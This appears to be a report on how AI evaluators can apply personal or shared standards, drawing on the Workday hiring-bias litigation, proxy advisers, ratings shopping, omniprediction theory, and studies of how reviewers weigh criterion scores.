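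In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin granted Mobley's request for preliminary certification of a collective. She held that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The group includes only people whose applications went through the AI, so employers that had switched it off did not affect her reasoning. It excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be like a spreadsheet maker.

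Lin also didn't think Mobley had to show the same effect at every employer. In large discrimination cases, she wrote, the effect is usually smaller or absent in some regions or divisions, and plaintiffs can still prove the overall effect with statistics. This is the argument for pooling in the first example above. If one system produces a six-point gap everywhere, a court that looked at each employer separately would usually miss it.

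The order was preliminary, and Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether they operate as one system. Mobley needed only plausible allegations at this stage, and the immediate result was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Lin said Workday could still show later that its AI does not work in a unified way, or that it only does what employers ask.

If the claim survives, that last point will be hard to settle when an AI system has inferred the personal standard. An evaluator that learned from the bank's records to reject older applicants would be repeating the bank's prejudice, but the vendor's software would be applying it to new people. A written rule is simpler, since anyone can see that the bank chose it. Lin considers how far employers' preferences drive any disparity a question that all the plaintiffs share.

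The dispute since then has been largely about who has the evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 29, 2026 ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because it has no right to demand that data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools itself.

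*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court returned to the customer data in July 2026. It found that the data sits on Workday's servers in separate, password-protected accounts, which Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. Privacy is a good reason for this arrangement, but it leaves each employer with only its own records, and the vendor can't simply combine them for a pooled audit.

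By late 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking to represent everyone affected in a full class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in two filings on November 10, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

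In the filings, Workday says that 112 of the employers the plaintiffs applied to had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 had not. The plaintiffs describe rejection or silence from both kinds. If older applicants did equally badly with and without the AI, that would be strong evidence for Workday. But most applications fail anyway, so lists of rejections can't show whether the rates were equal. Comparing the rates would require the ages and outcomes of all applicants at both kinds of employer, and Workday notes that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages.

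Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Workday has also argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2026. The age claim could still fail later on that ground, whatever the evidence shows about Workday's AI. Private lawsuits like this one now matter more because, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate-impact theory.

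### Glass Lewis gives up its house view

Workday denies that it applies one standard, but Glass Lewis published a single standard and then decided to drop it. Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, which means it researches the matters that shareholders vote on at company meetings, such as executives' pay and the election of directors, and recommends how investors should vote. Its main rival is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Here the investors are the principals and the companies are the evaluated parties.

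In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop issuing a single house recommendation in 2027. It would instead offer several perspectives, such as one closer to management's view and one for investors concerned with sustainability, and help clients apply their own voting policies. The firm said that its clients increasingly disagreed about how to vote and that AI had made it easier to tailor research to each client.

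It was also under political pressure. Company executives and Republican officials had complained for years that two firms swayed too many votes and favored environmental and social causes. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring proxy advisers to disclose when their advice rested on nonfinancial factors and when they gave clients conflicting advice on the same proposal. An adviser with several perspectives would give conflicting advice all the time. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked Texas from enforcing the law against them.

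In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to examine the proxy advice industry. He asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to review its rules on proxy advisers and to consider whether investment managers who coordinate their votes through an adviser are acting as a group, which can bring extra disclosure duties. An adviser that gives every client the same recommendation is more exposed to that charge than one that applies a different policy for each client. But the Texas law creates difficulties for advisers that apply different policies, so a firm could face legal risk with either approach.

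ISS, by contrast, kept its benchmark recommendations and continued to apply custom policies for clients who wanted them. It also began to offer research without recommendations. An investor who doesn't want to write a policy can still follow the benchmark, and a company can still read in advance what the benchmark requires.

Companies worry about losing that predictability. A board planning a new pay scheme can read Glass Lewis's house guidelines and estimate how the firm will judge it. If the company's 50 largest shareholders each have their own policy, the board may need to ask all 50, and some may not publish theirs. Errors are also harder to catch. A company can publicly correct a wrong figure in a house recommendation before the vote, but if the same figure leads to "no" votes under 12 private policies, the company may not learn of it until it counts the votes.

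On the other hand, a pension fund that votes by its own policy can't blame an adviser's house view. It has to explain to its members why it opposed a director, and it probably understands their interests better than Glass Lewis does. Nobody can observe before the 2027 meetings whether funds will write their own policies or mostly pick a ready-made perspective.

### Shopping for a lenient verdict

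A fund manager that hopes to run a company's pension plan has a reason to vote with the company's executives. If it can choose a perspective separately for each meeting, it can nearly always find respectable support for the vote it already wants to cast.

Shopping for a verdict is a problem when other people rely on the verdict and don't know how many other verdicts the principal could have had. The fund manager, for example, votes with its clients' money, and an employer shows its bias audit to the public. The bank isn't shopping when it relaxes its own standard for code, because it bears the loss if the code fails.

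Credit ratings are the best-studied precedent. A bond's issuer usually pays for its rating, and investors use the rating to decide whether the bond is safe. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) uses a model to show that ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest, because the issuer gets several ratings and publishes the best one. If three agencies make independent errors that average zero and follow a bell curve, the highest of their ratings will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With five agencies, the figure is 1.16. The effect is larger for complicated assets because honest ratings of them differ more.

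Agencies may also lower their standards to win business. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 bundles of debt from before the 2008 financial crisis. One leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger share of a bundle than its own model supported. Bundles that exceeded the model's share by more were later downgraded more severely.

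An AI evaluator with many standards makes it easier to shop for a favorable verdict. A bond issuer that wanted a better rating had to approach another agency and wait for its analysts, whereas a software company that needs a favorable safety review can reword its instructions to an AI judge and get another verdict in seconds. Repeating the same request to a consistent judge wouldn't help the company, but changing the standard between requests might. If a bad product has a 20% chance of passing under each of five standards, and those chances are independent, it will pass at least one of them 67% of the time.

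The operator can limit this shopping by requiring principals to choose a standard before they see any verdicts, and by publishing the number of attempts along with the result. If outsiders will compare verdicts, as investors compare ratings, someone other than the party that benefits should choose the standard. The operator's incentives also need watching, because a vendor paid per client loses income if its strictness drives a client away. New York's choice between a pooled audit and an employer's own audit would be harder to abuse if employers had to publish both.

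### What an accountable personal standard needs

These defenses work only if someone can establish which standard produced a verdict. To offer personal standards responsibly, an operator therefore needs to write each one down, log changes to it, rerun it regularly on shared test cases, and name an owner for it.

The written version should state the criteria, weights and threshold in words that the principal has approved. Clients of gpt-oss-safeguard already supply their policies in this form. If the written version was drafted from past judgments, the operator should check that it predicts the evaluator's verdicts on new cases, because a document that the evaluator doesn't follow would mislead an auditor more than no document would.

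The log records every change to the standard and to the software that applies it. For the bank's code reviewer it might look like this:

| Date | Change | Made by | Verdicts changed on 200 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Threshold lowered from 7.5 to 7.0 | Bank's head of engineering | 14 |
| May 20 | New version of the AI model | Vendor | 9 |
| June 2 | Weight of 0.1 moved from safety to speed | Bank's head of engineering | 11 |

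In the example at the start of the report, the bank's total for the faster code was 6.8, and the reviewer rejected it. With the June weights, the same scores give 7.2, so the reviewer would now accept the code. Both of the bank's changes were needed for this, since 6.8 is below the new threshold and 7.2 is below the old one. Without the log, the programmer could reasonably conclude that the reviewer was erratic.

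The same log should also record changes by the vendor. Strydom points out that an employer may no longer be running the product it configured. In 2024, after Mobley had sued, Workday bought HiredScore, which supplies two of the three features now in dispute. If an employer wrote down its settings in 2023 and never checked them again, its record would describe a different system from the one it runs now.

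Shared test cases solve part of the small-sample problem. The auditor can write pairs of applications that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's sex, and run them under every client's standard. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, one standard accepts only the man in 16 and only the woman in 4. The gap is again six percentage points, but now equals (16 − 4) / √(16 + 4) ≈ 2.7 standard errors. With 200 real men and 200 unrelated women, the same gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, because differences in their qualifications would add noise. Testing at this scale is practical, since pymetrics produced about 465,000 verdicts when it ran 939 applicants through 495 models for Bommasani and colleagues.

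Test cases can't replace real records. A standard may treat matched pairs equally and still disadvantage women through a criterion such as unbroken employment, which fewer women in the real applicant pool may meet. Clients might also tune their standards to a test they have seen, so the operator should keep some cases secret and replace them from time to time.

An applicant who wants to challenge a verdict also needs the record of her own case. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a protocol under which an AI system records each claim it makes about a candidate and the source it checked. Without such records, an auditor has to reconstruct the scores from computer logs. DCWP's simpler advice to employers is to keep records of every electronic tool they use in hiring, how they used it, and what other methods they used to evaluate people. Either kind of record should include the version number of the standard,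 because the change log is of little use without it.

The owner is a person at the principal who approves changes and answers for the results. *Pramana* and DCWP's advice both concern records, but someone still has to decide whether a six-point gap is acceptable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) therefore has auditors examine selection rates and also how an organization controls the risk of disparate impact and sets priorities for reducing harm. Without an owner, Strydom writes, an employer may have to justify undocumented settings after the person who chose them has left.

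Someone at the vendor also needs to be responsible for the parts that the client can't see. The bank can answer for its threshold, but it has no way to know why the model gave a piece of code 5 out of 10 for safety. A contract could make the bank responsible for its criteria, weights and threshold, make the vendor responsible for the scores and any standard it infers, and require both to release their records to an independent auditor. Such a contract wouldn't bind a court, but it would prevent the situation in the Workday case, where the plaintiffs asked each side for data and each referred them to the other.

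Companies have a legal incentive to disclose less. After Beeler's ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. That may be sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but applicants and customers then have to take its word that the tests went well. Strydom concludes that customers can't count on the vendor's tests to defend their own decisions. A regulator could change the incentive by requiring companies to publish basic results for each standard, with small groups protected, while letting them keep the lawyers' analysis private.

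## Can measurement be shared while each principal keeps its own weights and thresholds?

An auditor who has to check 20 personal standards would have less work if all 20 relied on the same measurements. The code reviewer in the first example works this way, since each of its three clients applies its own weights and thresholds to the same four scores.

The decisions can differ if each client's own engineer does the scoring. Suppose the research group's engineer overlooks a test and gives the faster code 7 for correctness instead of 9. The group's total falls from 6.6 to 5.8, just under its threshold of 6, so it rejects the change. The bank also rejects it, because it puts more weight on risk and requires a total of 7.5. The two rejections look the same, although the bank's reflects its priorities and the research group's results from a scoring error. If both use the shared scores, the research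 group accepts the change and the bank still rejects it.

Shared scores also remove some differences that aren't mistakes. The bank may call a change safe only if it can't interrupt payments, while the studio may only need the game not to crash, and a single safety score can't fit both definitions. The bank must also give the same verdict to any two changes with the same four scores, even if its engineer has a good reason outside the four criteria for preferring one of them.

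A mistake in a shared score affects every client. When the reviewer misread one function, for example, all three clients rejected good code. But any client that notices the mistake can report it, and the correction helps all of them.

### One forecast, many decisions

Measurement is easiest to share when it is a forecast of something that people can later observe. Suppose the reviewer estimates the probability p that a change will cause a failure within a month. A client can make two kinds of mistake: blocking a change that would have worked (a false positive, with cost c_FP) or accepting one that fails (a false negative, with cost c_FN). Blocking costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and accepting costs p × c_FN. The client should therefore block the change when

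p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This is a case of the general rule that a classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected cost (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). The table applies the rule to a change with a 10% chance of failure, with the cost of wrongly blocking a change set to 1.

| | Cost of a failure | Blocks above | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of blocking | Verdict |
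|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19 | 5% | 1.9 | 0.9 | Block |
| Game studio | 3 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.9 | Accept |
| Research group | 1 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 | Accept |

The clients agree about the code but reach different verdicts. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so each client needs to supply just that one number.

In medicine, a risk threshold reflects how someone weighs a missed disease against unnecessary care. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices* uses the physician's threshold instead. A physician who refers patients to a specialist at a risk of 10% will accept up to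 nine unnecessary referrals for each correct one. The same risk score can serve both kinds of threshold, but somebody has to decide whether the patient or the physician is the principal.

The formula works only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the changes given a 10% forecast fail, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibration isn't enough by itself. Suppose a quarter of all changes affect payment code and fail 28% of the time, while the rest fail 4% of the time. The overall failure rate is 10%, so a reviewer that gives every change a 10% forecast is perfectly calibrated. But the bank would block every change, including the low-risk ones it should accept, and the studio would accept every change, including the payment changes it should block.

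Multicalibration is stricter because it requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as changes to payment code or changes by new contributors. Computer scientists introduced it to protect groups of people from unfair predictions. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) showed that it also lets one forecast serve many principals.

Their result concerns loss functions, which specify how bad each action is under each outcome. The bank and the studio have different loss functions. An omnipredictor is a single predictor whose forecasts can be used with any loss function in a family. For each loss function, a simple rule turns the forecasts into actions, and the resulting decisions are nearly as good as those of the best rule in some comparison class, even if that best rule was designed for that loss function alone.

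Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that satisfy a mild limit on how steeply they change. Its average loss exceeds that of the best comparison rule by at most 2αB + ε, where α measures how far the predictor falls short of multicalibration, B is how steeply the loss can change with the action, and ε is a small allowance that is zero for simple error penalties like those in the table.

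The proof groups together all the changes that received the same forecast. Multicalibration means that the comparison rules can barely distinguish the changes in a group that will fail from those that won't, so they gain almost nothing by treating some of these changes differently from others. The best single action for the whole group depends only on the forecast and the client's costs.

For simple error costs, B is the larger of the two costs, 19 for the bank and 3 for the studio. If α is 0.01, the studio's average loss is at most 0.06 above the best rule's, but the bank's could be as much as 0.38 above. To give the bank the same guarantee as the studio, the operator would have to make α about six times smaller. The client with the largest error cost therefore determines how accurate the shared forecast must be.

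An operator should also store the forecasts, not just the verdicts. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which changing the relative weight of the two kinds of error changes which combination of features the best simple classifier uses, with no clear way to derive either classifier from the other. A reviewer that had learned only to accept or reject code for the studio would be hard to adapt for the bank.

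### What one forecast can't do

The guarantee covers a known class of loss functions. An example adapted from Gopalan and colleagues shows what can go wrong outside it. Suppose code changes have three yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and a change fails exactly when an even number of the features is present. No weighted sum of the features is correlated with failure, so a reviewer that forecasts 50% for everything passes the multicalibration test for weighted sums. Yet a rule that predicts failure when at least two features are present is right 75% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because the comparison class contains weighted sums but not cutoffs applied to them.

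*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a stronger theorem that covers non-convex losses. It requires overall calibration and multiaccuracy, which means that forecasts are right on average within each of many groups. The tests for multiaccuracy depend on the loss functions, so the operator needs to know roughly what kinds of losses its clients will have. Adding clients is less of a problem. In *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025), the limits on forecast bias grow only with the logarithm of the number of decision-makers, although computing time grows in proportion to that number.

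Clients must also agree on what they are forecasting. If the bank counts a ten-second delay as a failure and the studio counts only a crash, they can't use the same p. The reviewer could instead forecast the chances of several outcomes, such as no problem, a delay or a crash, and let each client decide how bad each one would be. Gopalan and colleagues extend their theorem to this case, but the number of possible outcomes replaces the 2 in the error limit. Sharing is harder if the same change would crash the bank's old computers but run smoothly on the studio's. The reviewer would then have to account for each client's system, so the clients could share a forecasting method but each would need its own forecast.

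The other constraint is the amount of data needed. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, point out that if the comparison class is unrestricted, making good decisions for every principal is as hard as learning the true probabilities. With ten features, their worst-case formula implies that halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. If the comparison class is suitably restricted, roughly four times as much is enough. They also prove that multicalibration needs more data than omniprediction does, so it isn't the most data-efficient way to achieve omniprediction.

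Checking a forecast takes data too. An operator would need about 180 changes with the same forecast to distinguish reliably between a true failure rate of 5%, at which a client like the bank would accept a change, and 10%, at which it would block it. Blocked changes provide no such data, because nobody finds out whether they would have failed. Having many clients helps, since the studio accepts changes that the bank blocks, but only if a failure at the studio is good evidence of what would have happened at the bank.

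Finally, an omnipredictor's numbers need not be accurate. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a predictor can be an omnipredictor even though its average forecast is wrong by at least 25 percentage points. This happens when the outcomes follow a pattern that the comparison rules can't detect, because even a poor forecast can then do as well as those rules. A bank that plans to treat a 10% forecast as a 10% probability should therefore ask for evidence of calibration, not just a guarantee about decisions. The paper also shows that a stronger guarantee, loss outcome indistinguishability, does require a form of calibration.

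### Learning how reviewers weigh their own scores

All clients can share the weights behind a forecast because those weights depend on evidence. For example, whether long changes fail more often than short ones doesn't depend on what the bank values. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* that in one setting, with unlimited data, a single weighted sum of features is enough for a whole family of loss functions.

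The weights that turn criterion scores into a verdict, unlike the scores themselves, express priorities. Principals often can't state these weights, so an operator may have to learn them from past reviews that contain both criterion scores and an overall score. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how to do this.

Researchers usually model the overall score as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score, which allows for minimums, diminishing returns and criteria that matter more in combination. They prove that when the true relationship is of this more general kind, in the worst case a weighted sum's error stays within a constant factor of the error of random guessing, however much data there is. A weighted sum can also put a fixed share of all pairs of items in the wrong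 order and make the less important of two criteria look more important.

Weights fitted to past decisions can misrepresent a reviewer's preferences. A reviewer who accepts papers only if they are both sound and novel treats the two criteria alike. Suppose this reviewer has judged 10 papers with both qualities, 30 that were only sound and 10 that were only novel. The best-fitting weighted sum, with no constant term, gives soundness a weight of 0.14 and novelty a weight of 0.43. Novelty looks three times as important only because more of the papers lacked it. An operator who asked the reviewer to approve these weights would be asking about a preference the reviewer doesn't have.

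Kitch and Shah's method searches all mappings that meet their assumption, with a penalty for differing from the nearest weighted sum. It sets the strength of the penalty by testing different values on held-out data. In simulations where the overall score depended on the weakest criterion, a weighted sum had about 1.2 times the error of their method with 50 reviews and more than 13 times with 1,000.

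On 332,349 hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the method predicted guests' overall ratings with 11.6% less error than a weighted sum. Much of the remaining error was unavoidable for any mapping, because guests who gave identical scores for cleanliness, service and so on still gave different overall ratings. The method removed 69% of the weighted sum's avoidable error. A weighted sum may therefore be good enough to predict a single noisy rating, but it is a worse choice for describing a standard that the evaluator will apply thousands of times.

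Using one AI judge doesn't guarantee one mapping from criterion scores to overall scores either. Kitch and Shah compared human, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. For each group, they found the mapping that best fit the reviews and measured the average squared gap between the actual overall scores and those the mapping implied. The gap was 1.25 for people, 1.14 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-4o, so one copy of Llama combined its criterion scores almost as inconsistently as thousands of human reviewers did. Both models are old now. The operator can easily avoid the problem by having the AI judge score only the criteria and using ordinary software to calculate the overall score.

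### The 16% estimate

Kitch and Shah then applied their method to all 75,859 reviews of the 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviewers rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's power to predict the overall rating, and presentation accounted for the least. One more point on any criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points if the other two scores were 1 or 2, but by about 1.2 points if they were 3 or 4. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it adds the same amount for each point on a criterion regardless of the other scores. It also fit held-out reviews worse than any other version they tried.

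The fitted mapping gives each review an implied overall rating based on its three criterion scores. The actual rating differed from the implied one by 0.9 points on average, and by more than 3 points in 1% of reviews. Kitch and Shah call this gap commensuration bias. They simulated a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings, ICLR's real acceptance rate. Replacing every actual rating with the implied one changed nearly 16% of the decisions.

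As at NeurIPS, many papers were borderline. In the same simulation, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed a rating by one step.

The 16% probably includes more than differences in priorities. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that area chairs make the real decisions, and that a reviewer may have a good reason for departing from the shared mapping, such as a quality that none of the three criteria covers. The criterion scores are also coarse. Two reviewers with identical priorities could both give a paper three 3s and still rate it 6 and 8, because one thought it nearly deserved 4s. Replacing their ratings with the implied one would lose that information. But a reviewer who picks the overall rating first and then adjusts the criterion scores to match would show no gap, however unusual their priorities were. The estimate also counts all decisions that would change,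 and some of those changes may not be improvements.

Even with these doubts, the result is a good argument for a common mapping at ICLR. The conference is one principal, and its reviewers judge on its behalf. If the conference has never decided that presentation should count for more than contribution, an author shouldn't lose a place because the paper went to a reviewer who thinks so. Kitch and Shah suggest a cautious use of the mapping, in which organizers flag unusual reviews for a person to re-examine.

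The argument doesn't apply to principals with different aims. The three clients' totals for the faster code were 6.8, 8.1 and 6.6, averaging 7.17. By the ICLR method, the studio's total is 0.93 too high and the research group's is 0.57 too low. But those gaps come entirely from the weights the clients chose, and correcting them would give the other two clients partial control over each client's decision.

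The method could still help such clients if the operator fitted a separate mapping for each one. It could then flag the bank's verdicts that depart from its own usual practice. Three criteria with four levels each have 64 possible combinations, so a new client with 20 past reviews would need partial pooling at first.

### A universal rubric that adjusts to the user

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) divides the rubric in a similar way. A language model first lists what any good answer to the question should contain, without knowing who asked. It then reorders the list for a particular user and adds anything missing. Finally, it scores AI answers against the personalized list.

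Each of the 200 test questions had four possible answers, only one of which suited the user, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one example, a user who dislikes fish asks for a Japanese dish to try.

| | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 27% | 37% | 34% |
| One-sentence reminder of the user's preference | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| PREF | 92% | 97% | 92% |

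Most of the improvement came from the reminder. PREF added another 4 to 8 points (8 to 16 questions). Fu and colleagues took the other two rows from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those tests. For LLaMA 3 70B, leaving out the personal step barely changed accuracy.

The rubrics' contents are more useful evidence. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 1,986 general criteria for the 200 questions and added only 153 personal ones, or 7.7% as many. For LLaMA 3 70B, the figure was 12.7%. About a quarter of GPT-4.1 Mini's additions were things to avoid, such as fish. So for everyday questions, users seem to share most criteria and differ mainly in emphasis and a few exclusions. However, each user had only one short preference, and Fu and colleagues note that code review may need richer criteria.

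PREF shares the list of criteria across users, but it doesn't fully share the measurement. The model that scores an answer also sees the user's preference and personal rubric, so it could judge the same factual claim more generously for a user who would like it to be true. Fu and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule that a good fit with the user must never make up for a factual error, but they report no test of whether the model follows it. It would be safer to score factual accuracy first, without any information about the user, and then apply the preferences in a separate step.

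### When the measurement contains the dispute

All of these designs require separating measurement from value judgments, but many common criteria involve both. For example, an evaluator can't measure how harmful a text is without some view of which harms count. One remedy is to break such a criterion into smaller questions and share only those that clients would answer the same way even if they want different verdicts.

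| Criterion | Questions clients could share | Questions that stay personal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Does the text contain working instructions? How likely is a reader to follow them? | Which injuries count? How much risk is the information worth? |
| Novel | Has anyone published this method? How does it differ from the closest earlier work? | Is the difference important? |
| Safe (code) | Which systems does the change affect? How likely is an outage? | How long an outage is acceptable? |

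Having clients answer a question twice can show whether it belongs in the middle column. If they disagree with each other in the same way both times, the operator should split the question further or let each client answer it separately.

Splitting a judgment into smaller questions gives the client more weights to choose, and a client that could barely choose four won't choose 20 with much care. Some judgments are also hard to split. An experienced editor may recognize an important paper without being able to say which smaller questions it does well on, and a rubric made only of those questions would leave out what she saw.

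The choice of what to measure is also a value judgment. If the reviewer never measures how much electricity a program uses, a client that cares about electricity use can't make it count by changing its weights. Clients should therefore be able to add their own criteria, just as PREF adds criteria for its users.

### A minimum that no principal can lower

Personal weights can also give a client too much freedom. The studio gives safety a weight of 0.1, so dropping from 10 to 0 on safety lowers the total score by only one point. Code rated 9 for correctness, 9 for speed, 4 for documentation and 3 for safety would score 7.9 overall and pass the studio's threshold of 7. If the safety flaw could expose players' personal data, the players would suffer most of the harm, though they had no part in choosing the weights.

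A shared minimum handles this before any weighting. The operator might require every client's code to score at least 4 for safety. The bank could raise its own minimum to 7, but the studio couldn't lower its minimum to 3. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) describes a decision rule with the same structure, in which an agent first discards every action that is forecast to break a constraint, then picks the most useful of those that remain. The constraints in that paper are the agent's own, whereas a shared minimum applies to every client.

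Minimums should be few, because each one adds a chance that measurement error will cause acceptable code to be rejected. If safety scores have a typical error of one point, code that deserves a 5 will score below a minimum of 4 about 16% of the time. With five such minimums, each one point below what the code deserves, and independent errors, the code would fail at least one of them 58% of the time, and it would fail for every client at once. A person should review scores close to a minimum before they lead to a rejection.

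Somebody also has to decide where to set the minimum. The law can settle part of this, but laws differ, as the Belgian and Dutch rules on hate speech do, so an operator with clients in both countries may need two minimums. The vendor shouldn't decide alone, since it can lose clients by being strict. The clients could vote, but the players whose data is at risk are not clients. Those players, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in any minimum meant to protect them.

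That purpose also limits what a shared minimum should cover. If a game runs slowly, the studio loses sales, so it can decide for itself how much speed matters. A compulsory minimum for speed would bring back a common standard, set by whoever chose the number.
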